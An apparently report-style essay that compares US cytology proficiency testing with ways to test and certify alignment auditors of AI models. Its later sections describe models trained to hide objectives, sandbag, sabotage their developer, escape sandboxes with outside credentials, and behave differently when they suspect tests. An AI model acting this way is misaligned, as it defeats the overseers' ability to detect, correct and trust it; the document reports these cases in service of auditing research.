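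CMS also misdescribed the legal obstacle. It said education programs do not meet the statute's requirements for "the number and frequency of slides to be tested." The statute contains no such numbers for cytology, and the department chose ten slides a year in its own regulations. The better argument for CMS's position is that the law requires on-site testing of individuals, which attending courses would not satisfy.

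A compromise between the two positions may have been possible. CAP told CMS that the department's reading of the statute dated from 1988 and that, as far as CAP knew, nobody had revisited it. The law requires the department to test individuals but doesn't say that those who do badly must lose their work. A program that gave each reader graded slides at work, and used the scores to decide who needed training, might have counted as testing. CMS would have taken a legal risk by trying it, and would have had to explain to patients why repeated failure no longer kept anyone from reading their slides.

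The withdrawal of the proposed rule turned out poorly for nearly everyone. CAP had asked for it, but then issued a press release regretting that the program had not kept pace with science and technology. Readers still faced the automatic failure they most disliked, which the rule would have removed.

### What guidance could change

In its memorandum on the withdrawal, CMS (2011) promised to carry out most of the recommendations through guidance and administrative policy. *In mandated cytology PT, fatal flaws remain* (Lane, 2011) listed ten items, but not all of them were changes. Programs would keep the four answers and keep setting their own requirements for the people who supervise the test. CMS would call slides "challenges," define a challenge as equivalent to a case, and avoid the word "fail." It would also encourage laboratories to join education programs.

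The other four items made a practical difference. They required programs to field-validate their slides, keep checking them, and withdraw any that no longer met the standard. Programs also had to disclose how they validated slides, give feedback on wrong answers, and describe their appeals process in writing.

Field validation was probably the most valuable of these, but the regulation still doesn't mention it, so the protection depends on CMS continuing to require it when approving programs.

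Guidance could not change the regulation's requirements, so the ten glass slides, the annual interval, the automatic failure, the separate scoring tables and the biopsies for LSIL all remain.

Later reviews of the laboratory rules have not changed the cytology testing program. CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022) updated proficiency testing for other kinds of laboratory analysis. CAP had called fixing the cytology program a key part of modernizing the proficiency testing rules in its comments on a proposal to do so. In July 2023 CMS requested comments on several of its rules, including those for cytology, and asked about matters such as who may stain and process slides.

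CMS and the CDC began a much broader review in July 2026. *CMS releases RFI on clinical laboratory regulations*, a notice from the American Hospital Association, lists breath testing, emergency preparedness and cybersecurity among the topics, with comments due by 14 September. *CMS RFI* (2026), a longer summary on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy, includes questions about remote checks of staff competence and new laboratory specialties, but nothing about the cytology test. It also describes the Enhancing CLIA Act of 2026, a bill in Congress mainly about tests that laboratories develop themselves. The bill would require the department to review the CLIA rules at least every five years, which could lead it to reconsider the cytology test.

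### Does skill fade between tests?

The groups that advised CMS agreed that annual testing was too frequent but disagreed on how often to test. The consortium of professional societies wanted a test every five years, while the American Society for Cytotechnology preferred every three. It argued that laboratories have other safeguards between tests, including inspections every two years and the review of a patient's old slides after a new high-grade result.

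Both groups relied on the claim that nobody had shown any loss of skill within a year. Solomon, the chair of CLIAC's workgroup, said the profession generally agreed that skills do not deteriorate over time. This is plausible for a cytotechnologist who screens slides every day, but much less so for some of the pathologists who screen alone. One CLIAC member said that many of them might do so as rarely as one day a year. The member thought it a double burden to test them as primary screeners, but people who hardly ever practice a skill are the most likely to lose it. A sensible rule might base the interval between tests on how many slides someone reads.

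The only direct evidence on the effect of less frequent testing comes from New York, where the failure rate held steady after the state moved to testing every two years. But the state had no comparison group that stayed on the annual test, and practice with the format, better slides and the departure of weak readers could have hidden a small loss of skill. Howerton of the CDC also examined Maryland's results and found them inadequate for judging how often to test.

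CAP pointed out that the national program can't show how often readers need testing, because everyone studies for and takes the test every year. CAP used this to argue that annual testing lacks support, but it weakens the case for a longer interval just as much. If readers maintain their skills partly because a test is always less than a year away, their steady results don't show how they would do with less frequent testing.

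Most readers outside Maryland and New York had presumably worked for years without a compulsory test before the first national round in 2005, in which 93% of cytotechnologists passed on the first attempt. By 2007, with practice and better slides, about 97% did. Cytotechnologists therefore can't have lost much of the skill this test measures by going untested. However, a third of primary screening pathologists failed, and nobody knows how many of them had lost the skill and how many had never had it.

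CMS could run a proper experiment fairly simply by changing the regulation for a trial period and choosing half of all readers at random to skip a year of testing. With the 8,535 people tested in 2025, each group would have more than 4,000 members. Under the simple model, a fall in average accuracy from 97.6% to 96.6% would raise the failure rate from 2.3% to 4.3%, a difference that would be easy to detect in groups of this size. Those who skipped a year would also be out of practice with the test itself, so CMS would have to rescreen some of both groups' ordinary slides before attributing a higher failure rate to a loss of skill. CAP asked CMS to set up a formal process to decide how often to test, but the department has never run such a trial.

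### The same slides on a screen

Digital images could solve several of the test's practical problems. They don't fade or break. A testing program could show everyone the same images, so readers would no longer be tested on different slides of unequal difficulty. It could also collect thousands of answers to a single image to check whether that image was fair.

The CDC had been working on its own computer-based test since the 1990s. In 1999 it finished the second version, CytoView II, which ran on a laptop and let the reader move around a slide, magnify it and change the focus. A cytotechnologist could mark cells for a pathologist, as on a glass slide.

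In *Comparison of Cytology Proficiency Testing* (2005), Gagnon, Inhorn and colleagues compared a virtual-slide test with Maryland's annual test. The virtual slides were images of glass slides from Maryland's program. The 111 readers, 52 pathologists and 59 cytotechnologists, took both tests in their own laboratories.

| | Glass slides | Virtual slides |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average score | 99.2% | 96.8% |
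| Lowest score | 90% | 70% |
| People who failed | 0 | 8 |
| People who failed, without the disputed images | 0 | 1 |

The disputed images were four virtual slides on which fewer than 90% of participants had agreed. Without them, the difference in pass rates was no longer statistically significant. Gagnon and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of test can be equivalent if the testers validate both equally well.

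That is reasonable, but a program would have to validate every image separately and couldn't rely on the record of the original slide. Maryland had validated its glass slides over 11 years of testing, so the four images presumably came from slides that readers could recognize under a microscope. Something about the copying or the screen seems to have made the images harder to read.

The study also could not show whether a reader who fails the glass test would fail the digital one, because everyone passed the glass test. Even if strong readers pass both tests just as easily, the digital test might be better or worse than the glass test at identifying weak readers.

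The rule proposed in 2009 would have allowed digital images in the test once CMS had approved them, but its withdrawal left the requirement for glass slides in place. Some laboratories have since begun to read patients' Pap tests from digital images, so the old objection that a test doesn't match normal working conditions now applies to tests done with a microscope as well.

CMS has become stricter about where people may read those images. ASCP's *CMS Memo Revokes Remote Review of Cytology Digital Images* (2025) reports that CMS withdrew the permission for remote reading that it gave during the COVID-19 pandemic, because the statute requires cytology screening to take place on a certified laboratory's premises. The change took effect on 23 March 2026, a month after ASCP (2026) asked CMS to reconsider, arguing that the law covers screening but not a pathologist's interpretation. Stevens &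 Lee's *CMS Soon Ending COVID Flexibilities for Clinical Labs*, a law firm's summary of the guidance, adds that readers must examine their proficiency test slides at a certified laboratory. Readers therefore couldn't take a digital test at home even if CMS accepted one.

### Other ways to test individuals

New York and Britain also tested individual readers, but their programs differed from the national American one. New York's regulator kept its test going for decades without making it annual. Britain's scoring was simpler and harsher than the American tables, since a single missed abnormal smear meant failure, but its organizers could identify weak readers by their record over several rounds.

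American rules start each reader's record afresh every year. A weak reader with an even chance of failing any test has a 50% chance of failing at least two of three rounds. Under the American rule, the same reader has to stop only after three failures in a row within one annual cycle. The chance of that over three years is 33%, even though retests would bring the total to about five tests. The chance of failing twice in a row at some point is 58%, but colleagues would then re-examine the reader's slides only until the reader passed.

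Counting failures over several years, like pooling scores, would help CMS identify persistent poor performers without adding slides to the test. Repeated rounds of testing in Britain identified three such readers, who all chose to retire, but CMS would need a rule for any who wanted to keep working.

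## Tests with known answers for alignment auditors

A cytology program can grade a reader because every test slide already has a known answer. Until recently, no tests with known answers existed for alignment auditors, who look for hidden or harmful tendencies in AI models. Researchers have begun to create such tests by deliberately training flaws into models and asking auditors to find them.

Alignment auditors examine large language models, which learn to answer questions and carry out tasks from huge amounts of text and then from further training. Developers don't write a model's behavior line by line, so they can't rule out a harmful tendency by reading the code. An auditor has to infer whether a model has one from what it does or from patterns in its internal activity.

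### Where judgment enters an audit

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a long report called a system card on the abilities and risks of each major release. One of its most recent audits was of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic gave the model more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep an AI system away from other computers. In most of them, the model could complete the task only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

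These percentages leave a lot to judgment, starting with the choice of what to probe. The sandbox scenarios can expose a model that takes forbidden shortcuts, but they would reveal little about whether a model flatters its users or subtly favors one country's interests.

Somebody also has to read the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did, but there are far too many to read in full. Researchers could not test everything by hand, so Anthropic built Petri, an automated tool that holds conversations with a model and scores them for worrying behavior. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that Petri produces about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions at the settings Anthropic uses before a release.

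The auditor then has to decide whether odd behavior shows a stable tendency. The 56 or so escapes might come from a tendency to break rules whenever a task is otherwise impossible, or from unclear instructions in a few scenarios. Mythos 5.2 made this harder to judge because it expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than earlier Claude models did. The fall from 21% to 3.1% could partly reflect better behavior and partly a better ability to recognize tests. Anthropic acknowledged that such suspicion makes the model's behavior in ordinary use harder to predict.

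Severity comes last. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behavior in high-stakes situations as low, a judgment that can't be derived from a count of escapes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published two months earlier, had raised the rating for catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Another careful group could have looked at the same incidents and chosen a different rating.

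These judgments matter because finding no problems counts as evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, cites the alignment assessment as one of the grounds for its claim that the company's models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. The assessment supports that claim only if the auditors would have found such misalignment.

Like a Pap test reader, an auditor has to find a few telling items in a mass of ordinary material and interpret them. But while a cytotechnologist can examine a whole slide, an auditor cannot try every possible conversation, and so has to decide where to look.

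### A planted flaw as a reference slide

The nearest equivalent of a reference slide is a model organism, an AI model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Auditors investigate the model without being told what the flaw is, and the testers compare the auditors' findings with the flaw they planted.

A model trained for the test is better than a slide in one respect, because the testers know what they trained it to do, whereas three pathologists can only infer what was wrong with a patient, even with a biopsy. The testers can also give everyone an identical copy, which solves the problem that held up cytology testing for years. However, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that human auditors can't repeat an exercise after learning the answer, so each model can be used only once per person.

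The testers still have to check that the training worked. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) recommends measuring how often the model shows the planted behavior with the trigger present and with it absent. For instance, a model trained to recommend low doses of medicine to one group of patients has not learned that bias if it recommends low doses to everyone.

It is harder to make sure that the planted flaw is the only one. The base model may already have had flaws, and training can add more. Treutlein and colleagues used two supposedly benign models in their exercise, and both misbehaved more than the models Anthropic sells. One of them, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false report. An auditor who flagged that model would have been wrong according to the answer key, but would have had reason to flag it. Some Pap test examinees complained of the same problem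 with slides graded as normal.

### The exercise of March 2025

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave an early demonstration of a test with a known answer in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They planted a flaw that can arise from the way developers train language models. During training, a second program called a reward model scores the language model's answers, and the language model learns to give answers that score well. If the reward model has odd preferences, the language model may learn to satisfy those instead of helping the user. Marks and colleagues trained a model to do this and to conceal it.

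*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original team planted the flaw. The team first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or needless decimal places. They then trained it on answers that exploited the biases, and used reinforcement learning, which rewards desired behavior, to strengthen the habit and teach the model to hide its objective. They left five biases out of this later training, so a model that exploits those too has learned something more general than the specific habits it was trained on.

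Four human teams investigated the model blind, and three found the hidden objective. One technique that helped was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. Researchers also found ways around the concealment that didn't require looking inside the model. Something about the biases came out in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own reply, and in 11.4% when it continued a text about an assistant's strange behavior.

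The exercise showed that people can uncover a model's hidden objective, but not how reliably they can do it, because four attempts at one model are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. It also scored teams, so a strong member could have made up for a weak one.

Sheshadri and colleagues then planted the same flaw in Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download, using a somewhat different training method. This model also exploited the held-back biases, but this time the two conversational tricks revealed almost nothing. A team relying on those tricks might have passed with the first model and failed with the second. Test models with the same flaw can differ greatly in difficulty, as can Pap slides with the same correct answer.

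### Teams and one individual

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities by doing badly on tests. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team of three or four people had to identify them. The red team could also give the benign models harmless oddities, such as switching languages, to cause false alarms.

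The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase. It caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and flagged all three benign ones. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further. The training exposed the sandbagger it had missed, but the team still classified just two of the five models correctly. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time. With so few models, the result doesn't show that the team did worse than chance, but it gives no sign that the team did better.

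Treutlein and colleagues came closest to testing an individual. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added the two benign models. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, correctly classified all five within a two-hour limit, using Petri's reports and transcripts.

| Exercise | Auditors | Models | Result |
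|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four teams | One, with a hidden objective | Three teams found it |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase 1 | One team | Two sandbagging, three benign | 1 of 5 correct |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase 2 | The same team | The same five | 2 of 5 correct |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One person with an automated agent | Three saboteurs, two benign | 5 of 5 correct |

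Coin tosses would classify all five models correctly only once in 32 tries, so Bowman's result is unlikely to be luck. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. This would have met the numerical standard in the British exercise, which required at least 90% for every sandbagging model and no more than 50% for every benign one. (The British referee also graded the evidence on how clearly it supported each accusation, something the Pap test examination never asks of a reader.)

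But Bowman had a much easier task than the British team, comparable to reading slides full of obviously abnormal cells. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. They also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to the company, which gave him more chances to notice.

The summary from Petri, the automated tool, identified only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had nearly always flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but it lost the evidence when it averaged and summarized thousands of them, as if a cytotechnologist had marked the abnormal cells and then reported the slide as negative. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

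This is one person's result on five models, and Bowman was also an author of the study. Nobody else judged the same reports, so we can't tell whether another auditor would have done as well. None of these exercises gave several auditors the same transcripts and measured how often they agreed. Cytology has had such figures for decades, and they showed which distinctions competent people could make consistently. It would be particularly useful to know whether alignment auditors who read the same transcript agree on how serious it is, because seriousness can't be determined from the planted answer.

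### Automated auditors and larger collections

Anthropic explained the small numbers by saying that auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. In July 2025 it therefore tested AI agents as stand-ins, since an agent can repeat an investigation with no memory of the answer. A single agent solved the exercise of Marks and colleagues 13% of the time, and many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings solved it 42% of the time. Another agent, built to search broadly, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviors, though a person had to review its transcripts. Anthropic had used the Marks exercise while developing its agents, so the first two figures may be somewhat inflated.

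*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection aimed at auditing, with 56 models. It covers 14 behaviors, including flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behavior has four models. Two learned it from documents describing it and two from example conversations, and the models in each pair then received different kinds of training against confessing.

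An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
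| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another AI model that writes many varied prompts, and it accounted for most of the difference. In two thirds of their runs, agents that had to continue raw text without a helper never tried the technique. Steering the models toward honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads.

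How the trainers planted the behavior mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. They succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points, and most did worse. A later paper, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, reports substantial gains from comparing a model's weights before and after its extra training, but again on models that had learned from documents.

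Some agents had the evidence but misread it, as can also happen with Pap slides. One planted behavior made a model grow peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

The repeated runs also show how much a single attempt depends on luck. With one set of tools, the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs. These runs differed only by chance, yet two of them would give opposite results about half the time. People may be more consistent, but nobody can check this by giving a person the same model twice.

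These success rates are not quite comparable with an examination score. Every AuditBench model has a planted behavior, so the agent never has to conclude that a model is sound, and nine wrong guesses don't lower its score if the tenth is right. The British team failed largely because of false alarms, which AuditBench doesn't penalize. Agents are also imperfect substitutes for people, since Anthropic found that they sometimes lose track during a long investigation in ways a human wouldn't.

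### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

These results all depend on planted flaws being a fair substitute for flaws that arise in ordinary training. The usual worry is that planted flaws are too easy to find, because researchers typically create them by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. This can leave traces that are easier to detect than those of a tendency that developed gradually.

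Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with 61 small models and three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They planted each quirk by seven methods and adjusted the training so that it appeared about equally often whichever method they used. They then tried four tools that read a model's internal activity. Some training methods made the quirk much easier to find with these tools than others did. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the model's original training data, often produced the models that were hardest to read. Models that picked up a quirk by imitating another model's answers were generally harder still.

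This is good evidence that success on the usual planted flaws can overstate what such tools would find in a real model. It is weaker evidence about auditors who mainly talk to models and read transcripts. The models tested were also tiny by current standards, with about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

Crude planting can also make a flaw harder to find. Wang and colleagues examined models that had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" according to a hidden rule. Many could no longer explain their decisions, so an auditor learned nothing by asking for reasons. Among 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues' study, those that had kept more of their general knowledge were easier to read with one common tool (a correlation of 0.76). An auditor could therefore fail because the test model was damaged, much as a Pap test reader can fail because a stain has faded.

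Wang and colleagues propose checking that a model organism still has its general abilities and that its answers and internal activity look natural. All 11 earlier projects in their table had measured the planted behavior, but none had fully measured whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation. They found that a gentler training method damaged the model less, as did averaging the trained model with the original, though too much averaging would also remove the planted behavior.

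A deeper objection, which better training wouldn't answer, is that real flaws may differ in kind from planted ones. Taylor and colleagues note that their red team trained underperformance directly into the models. Nobody knows whether a model that hid its abilities without being trained to would be easier to catch, because it might reveal this in its written reasoning, or harder, because it might adapt to the investigation.

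Unlike a Pap slide, a model may recognize a test and behave differently. Treutlein and colleagues leave saboteurs that notice tests to future work, but Mythos 5.2 often suspects it is being tested, which suggests that auditors already need to deal with this problem. An auditor who catches every planted saboteur that misbehaves openly may still miss one that behaves well whenever it suspects an audit.

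Audits of real models give some reassurance that the methods can find behavior nobody planted. Anthropic's agents found such behavior in Claude Opus 4, including a tendency to drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. But these discoveries can't show how many other behaviors the auditors missed, because misses can be counted only when the flaws are planted.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues give the most sensible reply to the objection. They recommend testing on many kinds of training, since nobody knows which kind best imitates the flaws of future models. This would keep an auditor from doing well by learning to recognize the traces of one training method. It would also be a reason to keep planted flaws that most auditors miss, which the field validation used for Pap slides would discard. However, even a varied collection contains only flaws that somebody thought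 to plant.

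## What a certificate for an individual alignment auditor would have to show

Researchers can test auditors on models with planted flaws, but the main laws and codes on AI auditing don't require anyone to take such a test. They require independence, expertise or experience, and these requirements mostly apply to the audit firm instead of the people who do the audits.

### What auditors must show today

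*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law on 6 July 2026. California and New York already regulated the safety practices of large AI developers, but Illinois has gone furthest by also requiring developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028 and cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

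An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law, including the safety framework the developer must publish. This work overlaps with an alignment audit because the framework must address the risk that a model evades its developer's control.

The audit firm must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in the safety of these models. The law doesn't specify how to check those people's skills. The audit report has to list everyone involved, and the lead auditor signs it to certify the results. A named person therefore answers for the audit, as a named reader does for a Pap slide, but nobody has to test that person first. A column in The Korea Times (2026) praised the law but said it left open who would perform the audits.

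Technology industry groups opposed the audit requirement because outside reviewers might have to make subjective judgments without recognized standards, according to *Illinois Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill Requiring Audits of AI Companies*. The groups were right about the judgments, but a developer's own staff make the same ones. If an audit depends on judgment, that is a reason to test the auditors' judgment.

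California passed two laws in September 2026. One of them, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public registry of auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may conduct the audits of AI controls that state law requires. Auditors must disclose any certifications they hold but don't need to hold any. The people a firm assigns to an audit must "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" for it, so one of them could have very little skill if the others make up for it.

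The same law is much more exact about individuals' conflicts of interest. Auditors may not seek a job with the audited company during the audit, or audit work they had material responsibility for there in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of these rules. Those standards also require competence, but an accounting license is little evidence that someone can recognize a model trained to commit sabotage.

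California's other law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models. The agency must consider whether an organization's staff have "sufficient technical expertise", which the law doesn't define. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which announced the signing, describes the framework as voluntary, and developers don't have to hire these organizations.

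*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety commitments of developers who sign the EU's code. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have to use independent external evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to one that already complies or they can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exemption resembles the old rule that excused most Pap test readers for a decade because no program was available to them.

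Private credentials don't fill the gap yet. In 2025 ISACA, an association of information systems auditors, introduced an AI auditing credential for people who already hold an audit qualification. The multiple-choice exam can test what they know about AI, but not whether they can find a hidden flaw in a model.

| Rule or credential | What it asks about competence | Test on models with known flaws |
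|---|---|---|
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | A competent firm with experience of hiring experts | No |
| California's registry, from 2029 | A team with the necessary skills between them | No, but the agency may add standards of competence |
| California's verification organizations, criteria due by 2028 | Staff with sufficient technical expertise | None in the law; the agency has yet to write the criteria |
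| EU code, voluntary | Qualified outside evaluators | No |
| ISACA's credential | An audit qualification and a written examination | No |

More rules are likely. MLex (2026) mentions a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July and quotes a policy analyst, Justine Gluck, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". California's agency could add a practical test without a new law, because the registry law lets it adopt further standards of competence. Registered auditors must also describe the basis for any claims about their methods' accuracy, and results on models with planted flaws would be a good one.

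No regulator appears to have proposed an examination for alignment auditors modeled on the proficiency test for Pap test readers. The design below is an inference from experience with that test, and nobody has tried it.

### How many models to test on

Suppose an auditor investigates *n* flawed models and finds the flaw in every one. The auditor's true detection rate could still be well below 100%. The usual lower limit on it is the rate at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time. That limit is 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 74% for ten models. An auditor who misses a quarter of flaws would get a perfect score on ten models a little more than 5% of the time.

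To show a detection rate of at least 90%, an auditor would have to examine 29 models without a miss. Showing at least 95% would take 59. In the first phase of the British sandbagging exercise, the team spent 32 person-hours per model. At that pace and 40 hours a week, which the table assumes, 29 models would take one auditor about 23 weeks, and 59 would take about 47.

| Flawed models, all found | Lowest plausible detection rate | Chance that an auditor who finds 95% of flaws gets them all | Working time |
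|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 74% | 60% | 8 weeks |
| 29 | 90% | 23% | 23 weeks |
| 59 | 95% | 5% | 47 weeks |

The second problem, shown in the third column, is that these examinations would fail many good auditors. An examination that required 29 correct answers out of 29 would fail 77% of auditors who find 95% of flaws, and these are probably people one would want to keep. Allowing one miss raises the number of flawed models to 46 and would still fail about two thirds of these auditors. An examination would need roughly 180 flawed models to show a 90% detection rate and pass four in five of them.

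Computing would add to the cost of an examination. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item on Senator McNerney's website, reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of model credits to investigate one incident at OpenAI. An examination case would cost far less to investigate, but even at $4,000 each, 50 cases would cost $200,000 per candidate.

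An examination needs fewer cases if it only has to separate auditors who judge 95% of models correctly from those who judge 80% correctly. A test of about 50 models would do this with an error rate of around 5% in each direction. The examination could also stop as soon as the result is clear, which statisticians call sequential testing. Under a standard version with the same error rates, a candidate would pass after 18 correct answers in a row and fail on making a third error within the first ten models. Mixed results would take longer, but a competent auditor would need about 30 models on average.

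Thirty full investigations are still too many. A better way to save time would be to test interpretation separately from search. Candidates could read 60 transcripts chosen in advance and judge whether each shows a harmful tendency. At ten minutes each, this would take ten hours. They would then investigate a few whole models, deciding for themselves what to probe.

The transcripts resemble slides on which a cytotechnologist has already dotted the suspicious cells. Scores on them could measure fairly precisely how well someone interprets evidence, but a few investigations would provide little information about how often that person finds it. To avoid misleading readers, a certificate would have to report the two results separately, with the number of cases behind each.

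### Choosing fair cases

The testers know what flaw they planted, but they also need to know whether a competent auditor could find it. CAP checked this for its slides by trying them on at least 20 working readers. If 20 auditors each spent 32 hours on one model, validating that model would take 640 hours, and validating 50 models would take about 16 working years. Those auditors could not take a test that used the same models, because they would know the answers.

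Automated agents could do much of this work cheaply, since they can investigate the same model repeatedly without remembering it. But they may overlook what a person would notice, as the *AuditBench* agents did when they mistook a model's growing enthusiasm for flattery. So people would still have to check a sample of cases, particularly those on which the agents did badly.

The examination should not discard a model just because many auditors miss its flaw, even though CAP's 90% rule discards slides that many readers get wrong. The testers could show the relevant transcripts to auditors who missed the flaw. If they then agreed that the model was flawed, the case would be difficult but fair. If they still disagreed, the testers should withdraw the model or use it only for research.

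The examination also needs clean models, ideally about as many as flawed ones. Without them, an auditor who accused every model would get a perfect score. The number of clean models should vary without warning, so that candidates can't work out answers by elimination. Including clean models roughly doubles the work, because showing that an auditor falsely accuses fewer than one in ten of them also takes 29 clean models without a false alarm.

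No one can guarantee that a model without planted flaws has no flaws at all. Both benign models in Anthropic's sabotage exercise misbehaved in ways nobody had intended. Referees who don't know which models have planted flaws should therefore examine the evidence for each accusation before scoring. A candidate who found a real problem that the testers hadn't planted would get credit for it. CAP used blind referees in a similar way, but only on appeal.

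### What the scoring would reward

Candidates will learn how the scoring works and adjust their answers. In the British exercise, auditors had to give each sandbagging model a probability of at least 90% and each benign model no more than 50%. An examination that marked answers by this standard could reward exaggeration. Suppose a candidate believed there was a 70% chance that a model was sandbagging. An answer of 70% would be marked wrong whether or not the model was sandbagging, while an answer of 90% would have a 70% chance of being marked right.

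A quadratic penalty removes this incentive. If *q* is the probability the candidate reports, the penalty is (1 − *q*)² for a flawed model and *q*² for a clean one. For a candidate who believes the chance of a flaw is *p*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

A candidate's expected penalty is smallest when the reported probability *q* equals the candidate's actual belief *p*. For a candidate whose belief is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%. Unlike Pap test examinees, candidates would also lose less for a mistake when they had expressed doubt.

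A pass mark brings back some of the problem, because a candidate who expects to fall just short may gain by exaggerating on the last few models, and one safely above it has little reason to be exact. Publishing the score instead of only a pass or fail would help.

A candidate's probabilities don't show whether they understood the flaw. Someone could correctly call a model dangerous because of an odd phrase that had nothing to do with its hidden objective. Candidates should also have to describe the flaw and cite evidence, and they should be allowed far fewer guesses than the *AuditBench* agents were.

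Severity is harder to grade because planting a flaw doesn't establish how serious it is, and experts may disagree about that, as they do about whether a lesion is low-grade or high-grade. A sensible test would leave severity out of the score until studies show which distinctions auditors can make consistently.

### Tools, time and help

A certificate would have to list the tools the candidate used, because the success of the *AuditBench* agents depended heavily on the tools they had. Candidates should therefore take the test with the tools they would have in a real audit, including automated auditors.

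A weak candidate who is allowed to use an excellent tool might pass by copying its answers, much as a pathologist can copy a cytotechnologist's. Testers could measure this by including cases the tool is known to get wrong. In Anthropic's exercise, a candidate who merely trusted Petri's summary would have missed two of the three saboteurs. Performance on such cases is probably the best evidence of what a candidate adds to the tool.

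This skill will matter more as auditors use developers' own models to investigate those developers. OpenAI gave METR the $400,000 in credits, and METR used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the incident. If the two models shared a weakness, the investigating model might have missed it.

Real audits also have restrictions that an examination might leave out. In Illinois, developers may require auditors to work on the developer's premises, may limit their notes and may forbid them to take copies away. Someone who does well in an examination with unlimited notes and a familiar computer may do worse under those rules.

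The most realistic test would be unannounced. An AI company could occasionally give its auditors a sabotaged copy of a model in place of the one it planned to release, then tell them before they finished their report. The auditors wouldn't know they were being tested, so they would have no reason to answer defensively. The test would also show how well they look for flaws when they don't particularly expect any. But each test would take as much time as a real audit, so a company could run only a few.

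### How long a certificate should last

Critics of annual testing in cytology had a good argument, because a high-grade lesion looks much the same from one year to the next. But the models that alignment auditors examine change, even if the auditors' skills don't fade. The conversational tricks that worked in the March 2025 exercise failed when other researchers repeated it with a different model, so an auditor who had passed a test based on those tricks might have been out of date within a year.

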